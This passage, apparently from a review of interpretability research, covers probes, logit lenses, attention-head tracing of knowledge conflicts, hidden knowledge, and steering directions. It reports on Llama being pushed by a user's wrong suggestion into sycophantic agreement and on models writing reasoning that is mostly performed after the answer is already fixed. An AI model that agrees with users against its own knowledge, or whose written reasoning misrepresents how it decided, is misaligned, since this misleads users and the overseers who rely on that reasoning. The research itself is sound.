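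The logit lens can also miss the start of such an effect. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, used science questions that Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly until a user suggested a wrong option. With the suggestion in the prompt, the lens gave all four options about 25% until layer 16, and then the wrong one rose sharply. On average, the right answer never had a clear lead for later layers to reverse. The researchers also found that replacing the activation at the last token with one from a run without the suggestion began to restore the right answer from about layer 12, so the user's opinion was already having an effect there in a form the lens could not read.

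### Settling on an answer before stating it

When a model reasons in writing, we can also compare readings from one token of its text to the next. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, did this without a probe. At each token they computed

δ = ln *P*(yes) − ln *P*(no),

where *P* is the probability that the model gives to a fixed set of phrases stating that answer. The model counts as committed from the first token at which δ favours its eventual answer by at least 2 (about 88% against 12%), provided that the preference never switches afterwards. The *lead* is the number of tokens between that point and the one where the answer can be read from the text. If δ for "yes" is 0.5, 1.2, 2.6, 2.1 and 3.0 over five tokens and the answer "yes" appears at the sixth, the model committed at the third token and the lead is 3.

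In one example, Qwen3-4B had to say whether the sum of four numbers was even, and it wrote several lines before its verdict. The measure δ indicated the verdict an average of 17 to 31 tokens in advance in the four main versions of the task, though the lead was shorter in a replication with cleaner templates. δ tracks the answer the model will give, even when that answer is wrong. In eight trials of a comparison task, the model committed to a wrong answer an average of 19 tokens before stating it. Zhang and colleagues say that δ is not a general measure of belief, since it depends on the chosen phrases. Steering could shift δ but did not reliably change the answer the model went on to write.

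In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, on multiple-choice questions. They trained probes to predict the model's final answer from its activations up to a given point in the reasoning. The probes combined information from many tokens because probes on single tokens did no better than chance. They also interrupted the reasoning to force an answer, and had another model judge from the text alone whether an answer had emerged.

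On MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests recall, the probes and forced answers often predicted the final answer near the start, long before the text revealed it. On one question about the term "New World Order", the probe's confidence was above 90% before R1 began to reason, but R1 still wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. On the harder science questions of GPQA-Diamond, R1's internal readings and its text improved at almost the same rate, while GPT-OSS still showed a noticeable gap between them.

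A probe might predict an answer that the model has not yet reached. Forced answers help check for this because the model has to produce them itself, though it gets a few extra forward passes to do so. The probe also looks useful in practice, since stopping R1 at 95% probe confidence on MMLU-Redux would have saved 68% of its tokens and kept 97% of its accuracy.

Other studies also find that much reasoning text comes after the answer first appears. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) reports a share of 41–52% of tokens across five models. In *DyCon* (2026), the correct answer typically first appeared about a third of the way through the reasoning for QwQ-32B and 43% of the way through for Qwen3-4B-Thinking. These figures may overstate how early models settle, because a model can reach an answer, abandon it and later return to it. Zhang and colleagues' definition excludes such cases.

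Early confidence can also be wrong and later corrected. On a question about printing part of a tuple in Python 3, R1's probe reached 90% confidence in an answer that was right only for Python 2. At step 38, R1 identified the difference between the versions, and both the text and the probe switched answers. Across R1's MMLU-Redux answers, backtracking, realisations and reconsiderations were about half as frequent per step when the probe was confident throughout. Boppana and colleagues found that neither these events nor the shifts in the probe consistently came first.

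### A rival belief or an unfinished computation

An early reading is most plausibly a rival belief when it is systematic and can produce an answer without the later layers, as in GPT-J. The objection is that every computation has intermediate states, and many of them would be wrong as answers. When Claude Opus 4.5 processed "(4 + 17) * 2 + 7 =", the top-ranked number in the Jacobian lens changed from 21 to 42 to 49 across the layers. It would be odd to say that the model believed the answer was 21 and then changed its mind.

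One way to tell the two apart is to steer the early pattern and see which way the final answer moves. Showing that later components use the pattern is not enough, because the model also uses 21 to get 42. Suppose layer 8 of the invented model encodes only whether sound goes with travelling through a vacuum, and later layers then apply "cannot". Steering layer 8 towards "true" should then move the final answer towards "False". If layer 8 instead encodes a verdict on the whole sentence, and later layers use it as one, the answer should move towards "True". If the answer does not change, we have no evidence that the model uses the pattern, although later components may have compensated for the steering.

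The early pattern could still affect other computations after later layers represent the opposite answer, because attention heads in layer 9 can read layer 8's output at every earlier position, regardless of what later layers did there. Anthropic's researchers have shown that a model can use one representation to answer different questions. They replaced the pattern for one concept with another, such as "France" with "China", in prompts asking for a capital, a language or a continent. Across sixteen such questions, the answer matching the new concept ranked first in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the change. However, these were patterns for concepts in the middle layers, and none of the studies of early truth readings or false examples ran a comparable test. Such a test could, for instance, ask GPT-J whether beets grow in soil after it has labeled a beet a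 sport.

For the invented model, we could put the claim about sound before the question about the two astronauts, then steer layer 8 towards "true" at the claim's last token. Suppose the model's direct verdict on the claim stays at 0.95, but its answer about the astronauts moves towards "No", which follows from the claim. The layer-8 pattern would then be guiding the answer about the astronauts while the later verdict guided the direct answer, much as Egan's chess player moves according to one belief and gives advice according to another. If the layer-8 pattern affected neither answer, or only helped to produce the later verdict, we would have no reason to call it a rival.

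## Tracing rival answers within one forward pass

Researchers can create a conflict by writing a prompt that contradicts something the model learned in training. The standard version makes a false claim, such as that the capital of Poland is London, and then asks for the capital of Poland. The model can recall "Warsaw" or copy "London", and both answers gain support during the same forward pass. The support for "Warsaw" comes from the weights and most of the support for "London" comes from the prompt, so researchers can trace each answer through the network and look for what decides between them.

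### Splitting a word's score into parts

Tracing is possible because a word's final score is a sum. The last vector in the residual stream is itself a running total, and multiplying it by the unembedding matrix gives the same result as multiplying each part separately and adding up. With *u* for the row of the matrix that belongs to a word,

score of the word = *u* · (starting vector) + Σ *u* · (output of each head) + Σ *u* · (output of each feed-forward network).

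Each product is one component's contribution to that word. (The formula leaves out the model's final rescaling, which multiplies every contribution in a given prompt by about the same factor.) The method is called *direct logit attribution*, or score attribution for short.

In this invented example, four components account for the scores of both answers:

| Component (invented) | Adds to "Warsaw" | Adds to "London" |
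|---|---|---|
| Head that retrieves facts about Poland | +3 | 0 |
| Feed-forward network that favours capital cities | +2 | +2 |
| Head that copies from the prompt | 0 | +5 |
| Head that suppresses copying | 0 | −1.5 |
| Total | 5 | 5.5 |

"London" leads by 0.5, which gives it 1/(1 + *e*^−0.5), or 62%, of the two words' combined probability. The feed-forward network raises both words equally, so it doesn't affect which one scores higher. If we remove the suppressing head, the score of "London" rises to 7 and its share to 88%. If we triple that head's output instead, "London" falls to 2.5 and "Warsaw" gets 92%. The top answer changes even though the score of "Warsaw" stays the same and no component in the example encodes whether the prompt's claim is true.

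Score attribution counts only what a component adds directly to the final vector. For example, an early feed-forward network that adds facts about Poland at the position of "Poland" may be essential for recalling Warsaw, but it gets no credit because a later attention head moves those facts to the last position.

### Ordinary recall is also a sum

Several answers gain support even when the prompt contains nothing false. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up the Facts*, studied prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of" in Pythia-2.8b, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters. They also split each head's contribution according to the token it came from, and found four mechanisms that add to the right answer:

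- **Subject heads** draw on the position of the subject and add its attributes regardless of the question. One of them adds support for "basketball" when the prompt asks which country Michael Jordan is from.
- **Relation heads** draw on words such as "country of" and raise many countries, whatever the subject is.
- **Mixed heads** draw on both positions.
- **Feed-forward networks** at the last position raise many answers of the right type without favouring the correct one.

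The model answers "Italy" because Italy is both an attribute of the Colosseum and a country, so all four mechanisms support it. Most of them would not produce the right answer alone. Chughtai and colleagues compare this to checking whether a number is divisible by 6 by adding one point if it is divisible by 2 and one point if it is divisible by 3. A number that scores above 1.5 points is divisible by 6, though neither check tests for that by itself.

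Their set of facts was small and handwritten, but the finding affects how we should interpret rival answers. In the Colosseum prompt, "Spain" also gets support from components that promote countries in general. This support is not evidence that the model has a second belief that the Colosseum is in Spain. A contribution to a wrong answer may reflect a conflicting representation only if it depends on the particular subject and fact.

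### Two founding studies

Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, paired 248 countries with other countries' capitals, such as Poland with London, to make 62,992 prompts. They tested GPT-2 and Pythia models, the latter up to 2.8 billion parameters. Models gave the remembered capital more often when the country's name was common in the training text, and copied the false capital from the prompt less often when that city's name was common in the training text. Larger models relied more on memory.

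Yu and colleagues then calculated the contributions of all 384 heads in Pythia-1.4b. One head in layer 15 consistently favoured the remembered capital. Without intervention, the model gave the false capital for 26% of the prompts and the remembered one for 43%. When they multiplied the values that this head passes on by −0.7, which reverses and shrinks its contribution, the figures became 86.2% and 4%.

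Moving answers toward memory was much harder. Strengthening the same head raised remembered answers only from 43% to 50%. Yu and colleagues suggest that changing attention heads may not be enough, since other research locates stored facts in the feed-forward networks. The head also had a narrow role. The words it promotes most are largely geographical, and the intervention failed on CounterFact, a dataset covering many kinds of fact, where both remembered and copied answers became less frequent. This suggests that the head supplies place names when they are relevant, rather than marking remembered information as true.

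*Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-2 small and the much larger Pythia-6.9B on 10,000 prompts made from CounterFact, such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". GPT-2 small gave the false answer, "Google" in this example, to 96% of the prompts. The difference between the scores of the false and true answers began to grow after the fifth of the model's 12 layers, and attention contributed more to it than the feed-forward networks did.

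A few heads in layers 7 to 10 copied the false answer, "Google". Two others, head 7 in layer 10 and head 10 in layer 11, supplied about 70% of all the contributions that favoured the true answer, "Apple". These two attended mainly to "Google" rather than to "iPhone", where facts about the subject are available. They lowered the score of "Google" but did little to raise that of "Apple".

When Ortu and colleagues removed both heads, the share of factual answers fell from 4.13% to 0.65%. They also multiplied each head's attention from the last position to the false answer by 5. This changed two of 33,264 attention weights and raised the share of factual answers from 4% to about 50%. In Pythia-6.9B, the same change to three heads raised the share from 30% to about 50%.

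### Recalling the fact or suppressing the copy

The two GPT-2 heads might respond to the answer being false, or just to the model being about to repeat a word. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, had already studied the layer-10 head on ordinary web text. In the phrase "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict a second "love". The head attends back to the first "love" and lowers that word's score, which makes "war" more likely. When McDougall and colleagues deleted everything the head does except this, 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions remained.

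These suppressing heads also cause some of the compensation that can follow an ablation. In a different task, McDougall and colleagues removed the main heads that copy a name. The suppressing heads then had no predicted copy to suppress, and this accounted for 39% of all the compensation by later heads.

In *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025) directly separated the two explanations by replacing the false statement in each prompt with the true one, so that the model had only to repeat "Apple". If the heads suppressed only false answers, strengthening them should not have reduced the share of factual answers, but that share fell steadily. In GPT-2 small, it was below 90% when the researchers multiplied the attention by 5 and below 70% when they multiplied it by 10. In Pythia-6.9B, it also fell below 70% at the higher setting, and the model often produced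 "the" or "also" instead.

This is good evidence that the heads suppress copying in general. It also changes how to interpret the 50% that Ortu and colleagues reached. In 62.3% of the GPT-2 prompts, the subject's name contained the right answer, as "Microsoft Office 2007" contains "Microsoft". With the attention multiplied by 10, the model gave the factual answer to 71% of those prompts but to only 23% of the others, and it gave neither answer to 45% of the others. The intervention suppressed copying of the false company, but the model could still copy the right one from the product's name, so many of the "factual" answers may have involved little recall. The gap was much smaller in Pythia-6.9B, where the intervention raised factual answers from about 30% to about 40% even when the name didn't contain the answer, so this larger model probably did recall more of the facts.

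The two heads suppress whatever GPT-2 is about to copy. They favour the true answer in these prompts because the researchers had put a false one there. The fall from 4.13% to 0.65% is real, but it does not show that GPT-2's knowledge is stored in those heads.

### How far the result extends

Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, re-ran the original experiments and found a flaw in the data. Ortu and colleagues had meant to include only facts that each model knew, but GPT-2 small's top prediction was right for 5,179 of its 10,000 prompts. In the rest, the model had no clearly remembered answer to compete with the false one. With better-filtered prompts, Dotsinski and colleagues still found the same decisive attention heads in GPT-2 small and Pythia-6.9B, and the heads that favoured the fact still worked by suppressing the false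 answer. They did not confirm that Pythia-6.9B encodes the fact at the subject's position.

The effect was weak in Llama-3.1-8B. Switching off the main copying head, or strengthening the two heads that most favoured the fact, raised factual answers only from 15% to 22%. The process may be spread across more heads in this model, or score attribution may be missing part of it, since about half of each answer's final score appeared in the last layer.

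The wording of the prompt mattered as much as the heads. When Dotsinski and colleagues asked GPT-2 small a question ("What company developed iPhone?") instead of having it complete a repeated sentence, about half of its answers were factual before any intervention, compared with 5% for the repeated sentences. The two sets of prompts were not identical, but the difference is large. With the two heads strengthened, the share of factual answers also varied with the prompt's first word, from 31% for "Review" to 50% for "Validate".

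The results also depended on subject matter. Strengthening the GPT-2 heads made factual answers more common than false ones in only three subject categories. All three were related to vehicles or technology, where product names often contain the maker's name. Campregher and colleagues found stronger specialisation in Pythia-6.9B. One head in layer 24 favoured the false answer when the answer was a place and the true one when it was a language. Its average effect was close to zero, so a search over the whole dataset would have missed it.

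Removing the same attention head can have opposite effects depending on how a false claim is presented, which is evidence against a simple division of heads into those that use memory and those that use the prompt. *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, a 2024 paper, proposed such a division. It reported that later layers contain "memory heads" and "context heads", and that removing one kind makes the model rely more on the other source, increasing the use of memory by 44.0% and of the prompt by 38.5%. In *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, Li, Chen and Tong (2025) compared two versions of a conflict in the small model Gemma-2b. The false claim was a single sentence in the first version and was supported by a persuasive paragraph in the second. They found the four heads whose removal most increased the probability of the false answer in the first version. In the second version,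 removing two of the four had the opposite effect. Removing one head in layer 9, for example, changed the probability by +0.13 in the first version and −0.17 in the second.

The effects of intervening on several heads can also offset each other. With the persuasive paragraph, Gemma-2b gave the true answer a probability of 0.03. Removing the head whose removal helped most raised this to 0.12, and removing the top three such heads raised it to 0.24, but removing the top ten raised it to only 0.14. Li and colleagues attribute this to each head's dependence on the output of earlier components. A head's role in a conflict thus depends partly on the prompt, and a "memory head" found with one kind of prompt may not have the same role with another.

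### Whether the losing answer is still there

In GPT-2 small, the scores of both answers rose through the layers until the end, even though the remembered answer lost. A rising score means little unless we know how other words' scores changed.

Some newer models may switch off the remembered answer much earlier. *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress* (Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick, 2026) tested seven models that accept text and images, with 7 to 72 billion parameters. Each prompt gave a false statement about a celebrity, building or artwork, identified the subject by name or picture, and asked for the fact. Models often gave the remembered answer at a higher rate with pictures than with names. The gap was largest when Gemma-3-12B was asked which country a building is in. It gave the remembered answer to 83% of prompts with pictures and 2% of prompts with names. For other models and questions, the gap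 was usually smaller and sometimes absent.

To explain this, Paraselli and colleagues stopped the token positions of the subject's name from attending to the false statement, and the model's answers shifted strongly towards the fact it remembered. When they repeated the experiment but restored the outputs that the feed-forward networks at those positions had produced in the normal run, most of the shift disappeared. So in the normal run, attention to the false statement made those networks supply less of the remembered fact. When the subject is shown in a picture, the model takes more layers to identify it, and the suppression comes too late.

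For subjects named in text, the answer may therefore depend less on competition between answers in the final layers than on whether the model retrieves the fact at all. A probe for the true answer at the last position might find little, even though the model has stored the fact and would give it if the false statement were absent. The researchers traced this mechanism only in the smaller models of three families, and only on the types of question with the largest gaps, so we do not know how common it is.

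### Conflict of beliefs, weighing of evidence, or neither

Since the probabilities come from a softmax, the difference between the two scores is the logarithm of the odds between the answers. In the invented example,

ln(*P*("London") / *P*("Warsaw")) = −3 + 5 − 1.5 = 0.5.

Bayes' rule has the same form, since the log odds after seeing some evidence equal the log odds before it plus a term for the strength of the evidence. We could read the −3 as the model's prior view of Poland and the net 3.5 from the prompt as evidence. The sentence would then have to be about 33 times more likely to appear if London were Poland's capital than if Warsaw were. On this reading, the model has one view, and the contributions are the considerations behind it.

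The comparison is more than formal if the prompt's contribution varies as the strength of evidence should, and some findings fit this pattern. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) repeated the capitals experiment on 31 models of up to 32 billion parameters and added other kinds of fact. Every model copied more from the prompt when a coherent supporting passage replaced the bare false sentence. The frequency effect that Yu and colleagues had found, which may mean that better-known facts are harder to override, appeared clearly in 17 of the 31 models.

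In other findings from the same experiments, copying did not consistently track the evidence in the prompt. Stating the same sentence twice provides almost no new evidence, but it raised copying to between 85% and 97% in every Pythia model. Changing "is London" to "is not London" should remove the support for London. It reduced copying by 42 percentage points in Pythia-12B but had little effect in the smallest Pythia model. An irrelevant passage about plant cells, inserted between the false statement and the question about Poland's capital, raised copying from 29% to 93% in Pythia-2.8b and reduced it by 39 points in one of the Ministral models.

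The largest effect came from the wording of the question. Qwen3-14B never gave the remembered capital when the prompt posed an ordinary question, but favoured it 95% of the time when the prompt continued with "Of course, the capital of Poland is". The false statement was the same in both cases, so a difference in evidence can't explain this. The wording may change the task instead. A question straight after a statement looks like a test of reading, while "of course" suggests common knowledge.

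Experiments on more recent models also suggest that the task affects which answer a model gives. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) gave five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, 450 questions about facts such as who directed a film. When one false sentence preceded the question, Claude followed it 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. When the models first gave their own answers and then received the false sentence as a new source, the figures fell to 85.1% and 84.0%. In this second condition, all five models followed the false sentence less often for well-known facts than for obscure ones. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, followed it for 85% of obscure facts but only 54% of well-known ones, as we would expect if the sentence competed with what the model had learned in training.

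Jeripity Venkata also changed only the instruction. The models followed the false sentence nearly every time when told to answer from the document, and between 6% and 71% of the time, depending on the model, when told to use their own knowledge. At least in the models with low percentages, the remembered fact had remained available, and "London" would be an answer about the text more than a claim about Poland. The model would be like Norby's speaker, who goes along with talk of a gold tooth.

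The head-level experiments stop at the first answer, which isn't enough to distinguish these possibilities. A follow-up question would reveal more. Suppose the model has named London as the capital of Poland, and we ask in the same conversation which river flows through the capital of Poland. Since Warsaw is on the Vistula and London is on the Thames, the answer would indicate which city the model is using.

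| Reading | Expected answers after "London" has won |
|---|---|
| The model weighed the evidence | "Thames", changing back to "Vistula" if we add that the first sentence was a misprint |
| The model has conflicting beliefs | "Thames" in some tasks and "Vistula" in others, with related answers changing together |
| The model followed the task | "Thames" while the task is to use the text, "Vistula" once the task calls for real facts |
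| The model copied a word | "Vistula", because the prompt does not contain "Thames" |

For GPT-2 small, copying is the most plausible explanation. Its false answers became far less common when the question no longer repeated the sentence, and the heads that opposed them also opposed true statements. For the models that Jeripity Venkata tested, a mixture of following the task and weighing evidence is a better explanation. None of these experiments gives much support to a conflict of beliefs. In such a conflict, both answers would have high scores, and the losing one would also keep guiding something separately, as a fragment does. A contribution that only lowers the winner's probability does not do this.

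The model would answer the question about the river similarly whether it had conflicting beliefs or was only following the task, because in both cases the situation determines which capital it uses. The two explanations differ on whether the model believes the false statement while using it. We could ask it, before it returns to real facts, whether Poland's capital is really London. "No" would suggest that it was only going along with the text, but "yes" would be harder to interpret, since the model might still be following the task.

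The river test also needs a control. A model that cannot combine two facts might answer "Vistula" from a simple association with Poland, whichever city it has accepted as the capital. We should first check that the model can combine a fact from the prompt with one from memory when nothing in memory conflicts with the prompt. For instance, we could state that an invented country has London as its capital and ask which river flows through that country's capital.

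## Testing which representation drives the answer

A probe can pick the right answer to a question that the model gets wrong. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, gave the first careful analysis of such disagreements and found that most have explanations other than the model knowing the truth and giving a different answer.

They took two readings for each question. One was the probability that an early open model, GPT2-XL or GPT-J, gave to the right answer when the only alternative was a wrong one. The other came from a linear probe, which they had trained on the model's final layer to classify pairs of questions and answers as correct or incorrect. They sorted the disagreements into three classes:

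- **Confabulation:** the model is confident in a wrong answer, and the probe is unsure.
- **Deception:** the model is confident in a wrong answer, and the probe is confident in the right one.
- **Heterogeneity:** the model and the probe are each more accurate on different groups of questions.

"Deception" describes only the two probabilities here, and Liu and colleagues do not claim that the models intended to mislead anyone. Heterogeneity appears only across several questions, so this invented example uses two questions for it:

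| Invented case | Model's probability for the right answer | Probe's probability for the right answer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confabulation | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| Deception | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Heterogeneity, question A | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.675 |
| Heterogeneity, question B | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.675 |

In the confabulation case the probe is right, but a well-calibrated probe that gives a probability of 0.55 will be wrong on 45% of such questions. The probe does better than the model mainly because its probabilities are less confident. In the heterogeneity case the model and the probe each get one of the two questions wrong, while their average gets both right.

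Confident contradictions were rare on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions from web searches, and on SciQ, a set of science exam questions. On both, the model was right and the probe wrong nearly as often as the reverse. Only CREAK, a set of true and false statements, produced a significant number of "deception" cases, and the probe also made many errors there. GPT-J's own answers on CREAK were 50.4% accurate, about chance. Liu and colleagues used only one wording of the prompt and think a better one could substantially change the pattern.

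A weighted average of the model's and the probe's readings was more accurate than the probe alone in four of the six combinations of model and dataset. For GPT-J on SciQ, accuracy was 84.1% for the model, 88.6% for the probe and 90.5% for the average, so the model's answers contained some information that the probe did not capture. The probe also had an unfair advantage because, unlike the model, it had been trained on labelled examples. After Liu and colleagues trained GPT2-XL on correct answers, it was more accurate than the probe by 6.9 percentage points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK, but less accurate by 1.7 on BoolQ.

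### Right answers that a model does not give

Later studies found larger gaps. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, sampled 30 answers to each question from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and used a probe to choose among them. The probe read the activations at the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in a longer sentence about Connecticut, where errors were easiest to detect. Choosing with the probe raised Mistral-7B-Instruct's accuracy by as much as 30–40 percentage points on trivia questions that the model mostly got wrong but sometimes got right, or on which a right and a wrong answer were about equally common. It made little difference on questions that the model usually got right. On kinds of task they had not been trained on, the probes rarely beat a simple score based on the model's output probabilities.

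Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, proposed a definition of *hidden knowledge*. They pair every right answer to a question with every plausible wrong one and measure

*K* = pairs in which the right answer scores higher / all pairs.

A model has hidden knowledge if a score computed from its activations gives a clearly higher *K*, on average over many facts, than any score computed from its output probabilities. One of their examples is the question "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a bus from Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. These are the scores for Gemma-2-9B:

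| Answer | Probability of writing it | Probability of "True" when asked if it is correct | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (right) | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (right) | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| *K* | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

The study tested three models on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. On average, *K* was 40% higher for the probe than for the best output score. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama-3-8B. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced it in 1,000 attempts.

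Gekhman and colleagues call a *K* of 1 perfect knowledge, which overstates the result. In the Volvo example, every probe score is below 0.5, so the probe classifies even the right answers as probably wrong, and "Volvo" scores only 0.015 higher than "BMW Group". The researchers also had to add "Volvo Buses" to the list because Gemma never generated it. The result is evidence that the model can recognise some answers it cannot produce, like Egan's Lucille, who could not name the youngest von Trapp child but said yes to "Gretl".

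### How much of the gap remains in newer models

Some judgments that seem hidden inside a model can be read from its output scores. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked Qwen3-0.6B whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half of them did, but the model answered "YES" every time. A probe separated the valid conclusions from the invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.96, but the difference between the model's output scores for "YES" and "NO" also separated them, with an AUROC of 0.89.

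That difference was above zero for every conclusion, so the model always answered "YES". If the difference were, for example, 6 for each valid conclusion and 4 for each invalid one, moving the threshold from 0 to 5 would make every answer correct. In the experiment, choosing a better threshold raised accuracy from 50% to 81%, and putting four worked examples in the prompt helped about as much. The probe's AUROC was higher than that of the output scores by 0.076 in this model and by 0.008 in the 8-billion-parameter version. The shifted thresholds that Smolin and Wilder found in weaker models are a similar problem.

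A shifted threshold cannot explain the results in *Inside-Out*, because *K* depends only on how the answers to a question are ranked. Villuri and colleagues raise another concern about studies in which the model writes its own answers. In their tests, ten visible features of the text, such as its length and format, predicted correctness at least as well as the probes did. Such features should matter less for answers as short as "BMW", but it is still worth comparing a probe with them before crediting it with finding hidden knowledge.

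The gap may also shrink as models grow. *LUMOS* (2026) reports that it narrowed between models with 7 and 13 billion parameters and reversed at 32 billion, where the model's answers ranked higher than the probe's in one comparison. Outside researchers cannot train probes on the largest commercial models, whose activations are not public. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) therefore tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, using only the models' answers.

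They counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply it after reading the Wikipedia text that leads up to it. They counted it as known if the model could also answer four questions about it, two in each direction. For instance, a model might correctly say where Oasis played their first gig but not which band first played at the Boardwalk club. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95–98% of the 2,150 facts, but without written reasoning they failed to recall about a quarter to a third of them. With reasoning, this fell to 11–12%.

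Reversed questions were harder than direct ones for nearly every model when it had to produce the answer, but no harder when it could choose from a list. Rare facts showed a similar pattern. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited pages and 99.5% of those from the most-visited ones, but without reasoning it could recall only 63.3% and 84.6% of those encoded facts, respectively. Calderon and colleagues suggest that much hidden knowledge may consist of facts that a model can use in some contexts but not others. Elga and Rayo's access tables describe this well without requiring two contradictory beliefs, since a model that cannot recall Oasis need not believe that some other band played at the Boardwalk.

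### Directions that detect truth and directions that change answers

A probe may rely on features that the model hardly uses, as Tiwari and colleagues found. Most accounts of belief require a belief to guide something, so a verdict that can be decoded but has no effect is weak evidence of belief.

Researchers test whether the model uses an encoded verdict by changing the encoding. Ablation tests whether the answer depended on the encoding, and steering tests whether a different value would produce a different answer. If the model uses the encoding as a verdict on a claim, the change should affect both its direct answers about the claim and its answers to questions that depend on the claim.

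The obvious direction to steer along is the probe's own, but it is often a poor choice. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared a whole range of directions given by

*w* ∝ (Σ + λ*I*)⁻¹ Δμ.

Here Δμ is the average activation for true statements minus the average for false ones, Σ measures how much activations vary among statements with the same truth value, and *I* is the identity matrix. When λ is small, the direction gives little weight to dimensions that vary a lot for reasons unrelated to truth. When λ is very large, the direction is the difference between the averages.

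Suppose activations have two independent entries, with variances of 100 and 1, and Δμ is (10, 2). With λ = 0, the direction is (10/100, 2/1) = (0.1, 2), so the probe gives almost no weight to the first entry because it is noisy. With a very large λ, the direction is proportional to (10, 2). If later layers rely mostly on the first entry, steering along the λ = 0 direction will barely change the answer, even though that probe separates true statements from false ones well.

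Sadeghi and Becker tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B on truthfulness and on whether reviews were positive or negative. To compare directions fairly, they scaled each one to disturb the model's predictions on unrelated sentences by the same amount. The best probes had AUROCs of 0.96–0.98, compared with 0.60–0.89 for the difference-in-means direction. But on truthfulness, the best probe's direction moved the model towards true answers only 21–64% as much as the difference-in-means direction did. On reviews, the two steered about equally well. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best direction for steering was closer to the difference-in-means direction than the best direction for probing was.

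Marks and Tegmark's comparison of two fixed directions had suggested the same conclusion, and Ying and colleagues found that their most general truth direction steered worse than domain-specific ones. If steering along a probe's direction has no effect, the model may still use the information the probe detects. Sadeghi and Becker advise checking how well a probe's direction steers the model before using it for steering.

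### Strengthening the losing answer

In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) studied two rival answers while a model reasoned in writing. In one prompt, they told the model that, according to Encyclopedia Britannica, Fiat manufactured the Infiniti QX, and then asked who manufactured it. The remembered answer was Nissan.

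To measure how strongly each answer was present, they copied activations from the reasoning into the position of "x" in a separate prompt, "Sure, I'll tell you about x", and checked which names appeared in the model's continuation. The *belief dominance* of an answer is the share of activations that led the model to produce its name. If Nissan appeared for 30% of them and Fiat for 50%, Nissan's belief dominance minus Fiat's would be −0.20.

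For Gemma-3-27B, the median difference was 0.45 in favour of the remembered answer when the prompt suggested no rival, and 0.34 when the prompt mentioned the rival in an irrelevant sentence. When the prompt asserted the rival as the answer, the difference was 0.35 in favour of the rival. In Llama-3.3-70B, assertion reduced the difference from 0.61 to 0.21, so the remembered answer stayed ahead. In both models, the dominant answer was usually also the final one.

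The researchers then took an activation that encoded the losing answer and added it repeatedly during the reasoning. The gap between the two answers' final scores moved in the expected direction in 66.7–85.4% of cases, depending on the model, the task and the answer they strengthened. They counted any such movement as a success, even if the answer did not change.

They compared these rates with 50%, assuming that a meaningless change would move the gap in either direction equally often. But they always strengthened the losing answer, so a disturbance that only made the model less certain would also tend to move the gap in the expected direction. The effect of a random vector of the same size is a better comparison.

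Dominance also measures whether a concept such as Fiat is present, not whether the model accepts the claim that Fiat made the car. A model that writes "Fiat did not make this car" represents Fiat too. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues use "belief" for any representation that arises in response to the prompt and can guide what the model does. Their evidence is fairly good by that standard. But to show that the model had accepted the claim, they would also need to find that strengthening the representation of Fiat changed answers to related questions, such as which country the manufacturer comes from.

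### Confidence and the ability to solve a problem

*Confidence is Not Competence* describes an intervention that reversed a probe's prediction without changing the model's performance. Sanyal, Pandey and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict, from the last token of a problem, whether a model would solve it. With solved and unsolved problems balanced by topic and length, the probes were 70–75% accurate. They then steered three models, with 4 to 24 billion parameters, towards "solved". On hard mathematics problems, the probe's average prediction of success rose from 0.04 to 0.97, while the share of problems solved stayed at 8.4%. Results were similar for logic puzzles, programming and planning.

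They conclude that a model's belief about whether it can solve a problem is a passive observer of its reasoning. The experiment does not establish this, because the direction they added came from the weights of the same probe that measured the change. Adding α*w* to an activation always raises the probe's raw score by a fixed amount:

*w* · (*h* + α*w*) = *w* · *h* + α(*w* · *w*).

Increasing the score from −3.2 to 3.5 raises the probe's output from 0.04 to 0.97, whether or not the change affects any later layer. Sadeghi and Becker's results also suggest that a probe's weights may be a poor direction for steering.

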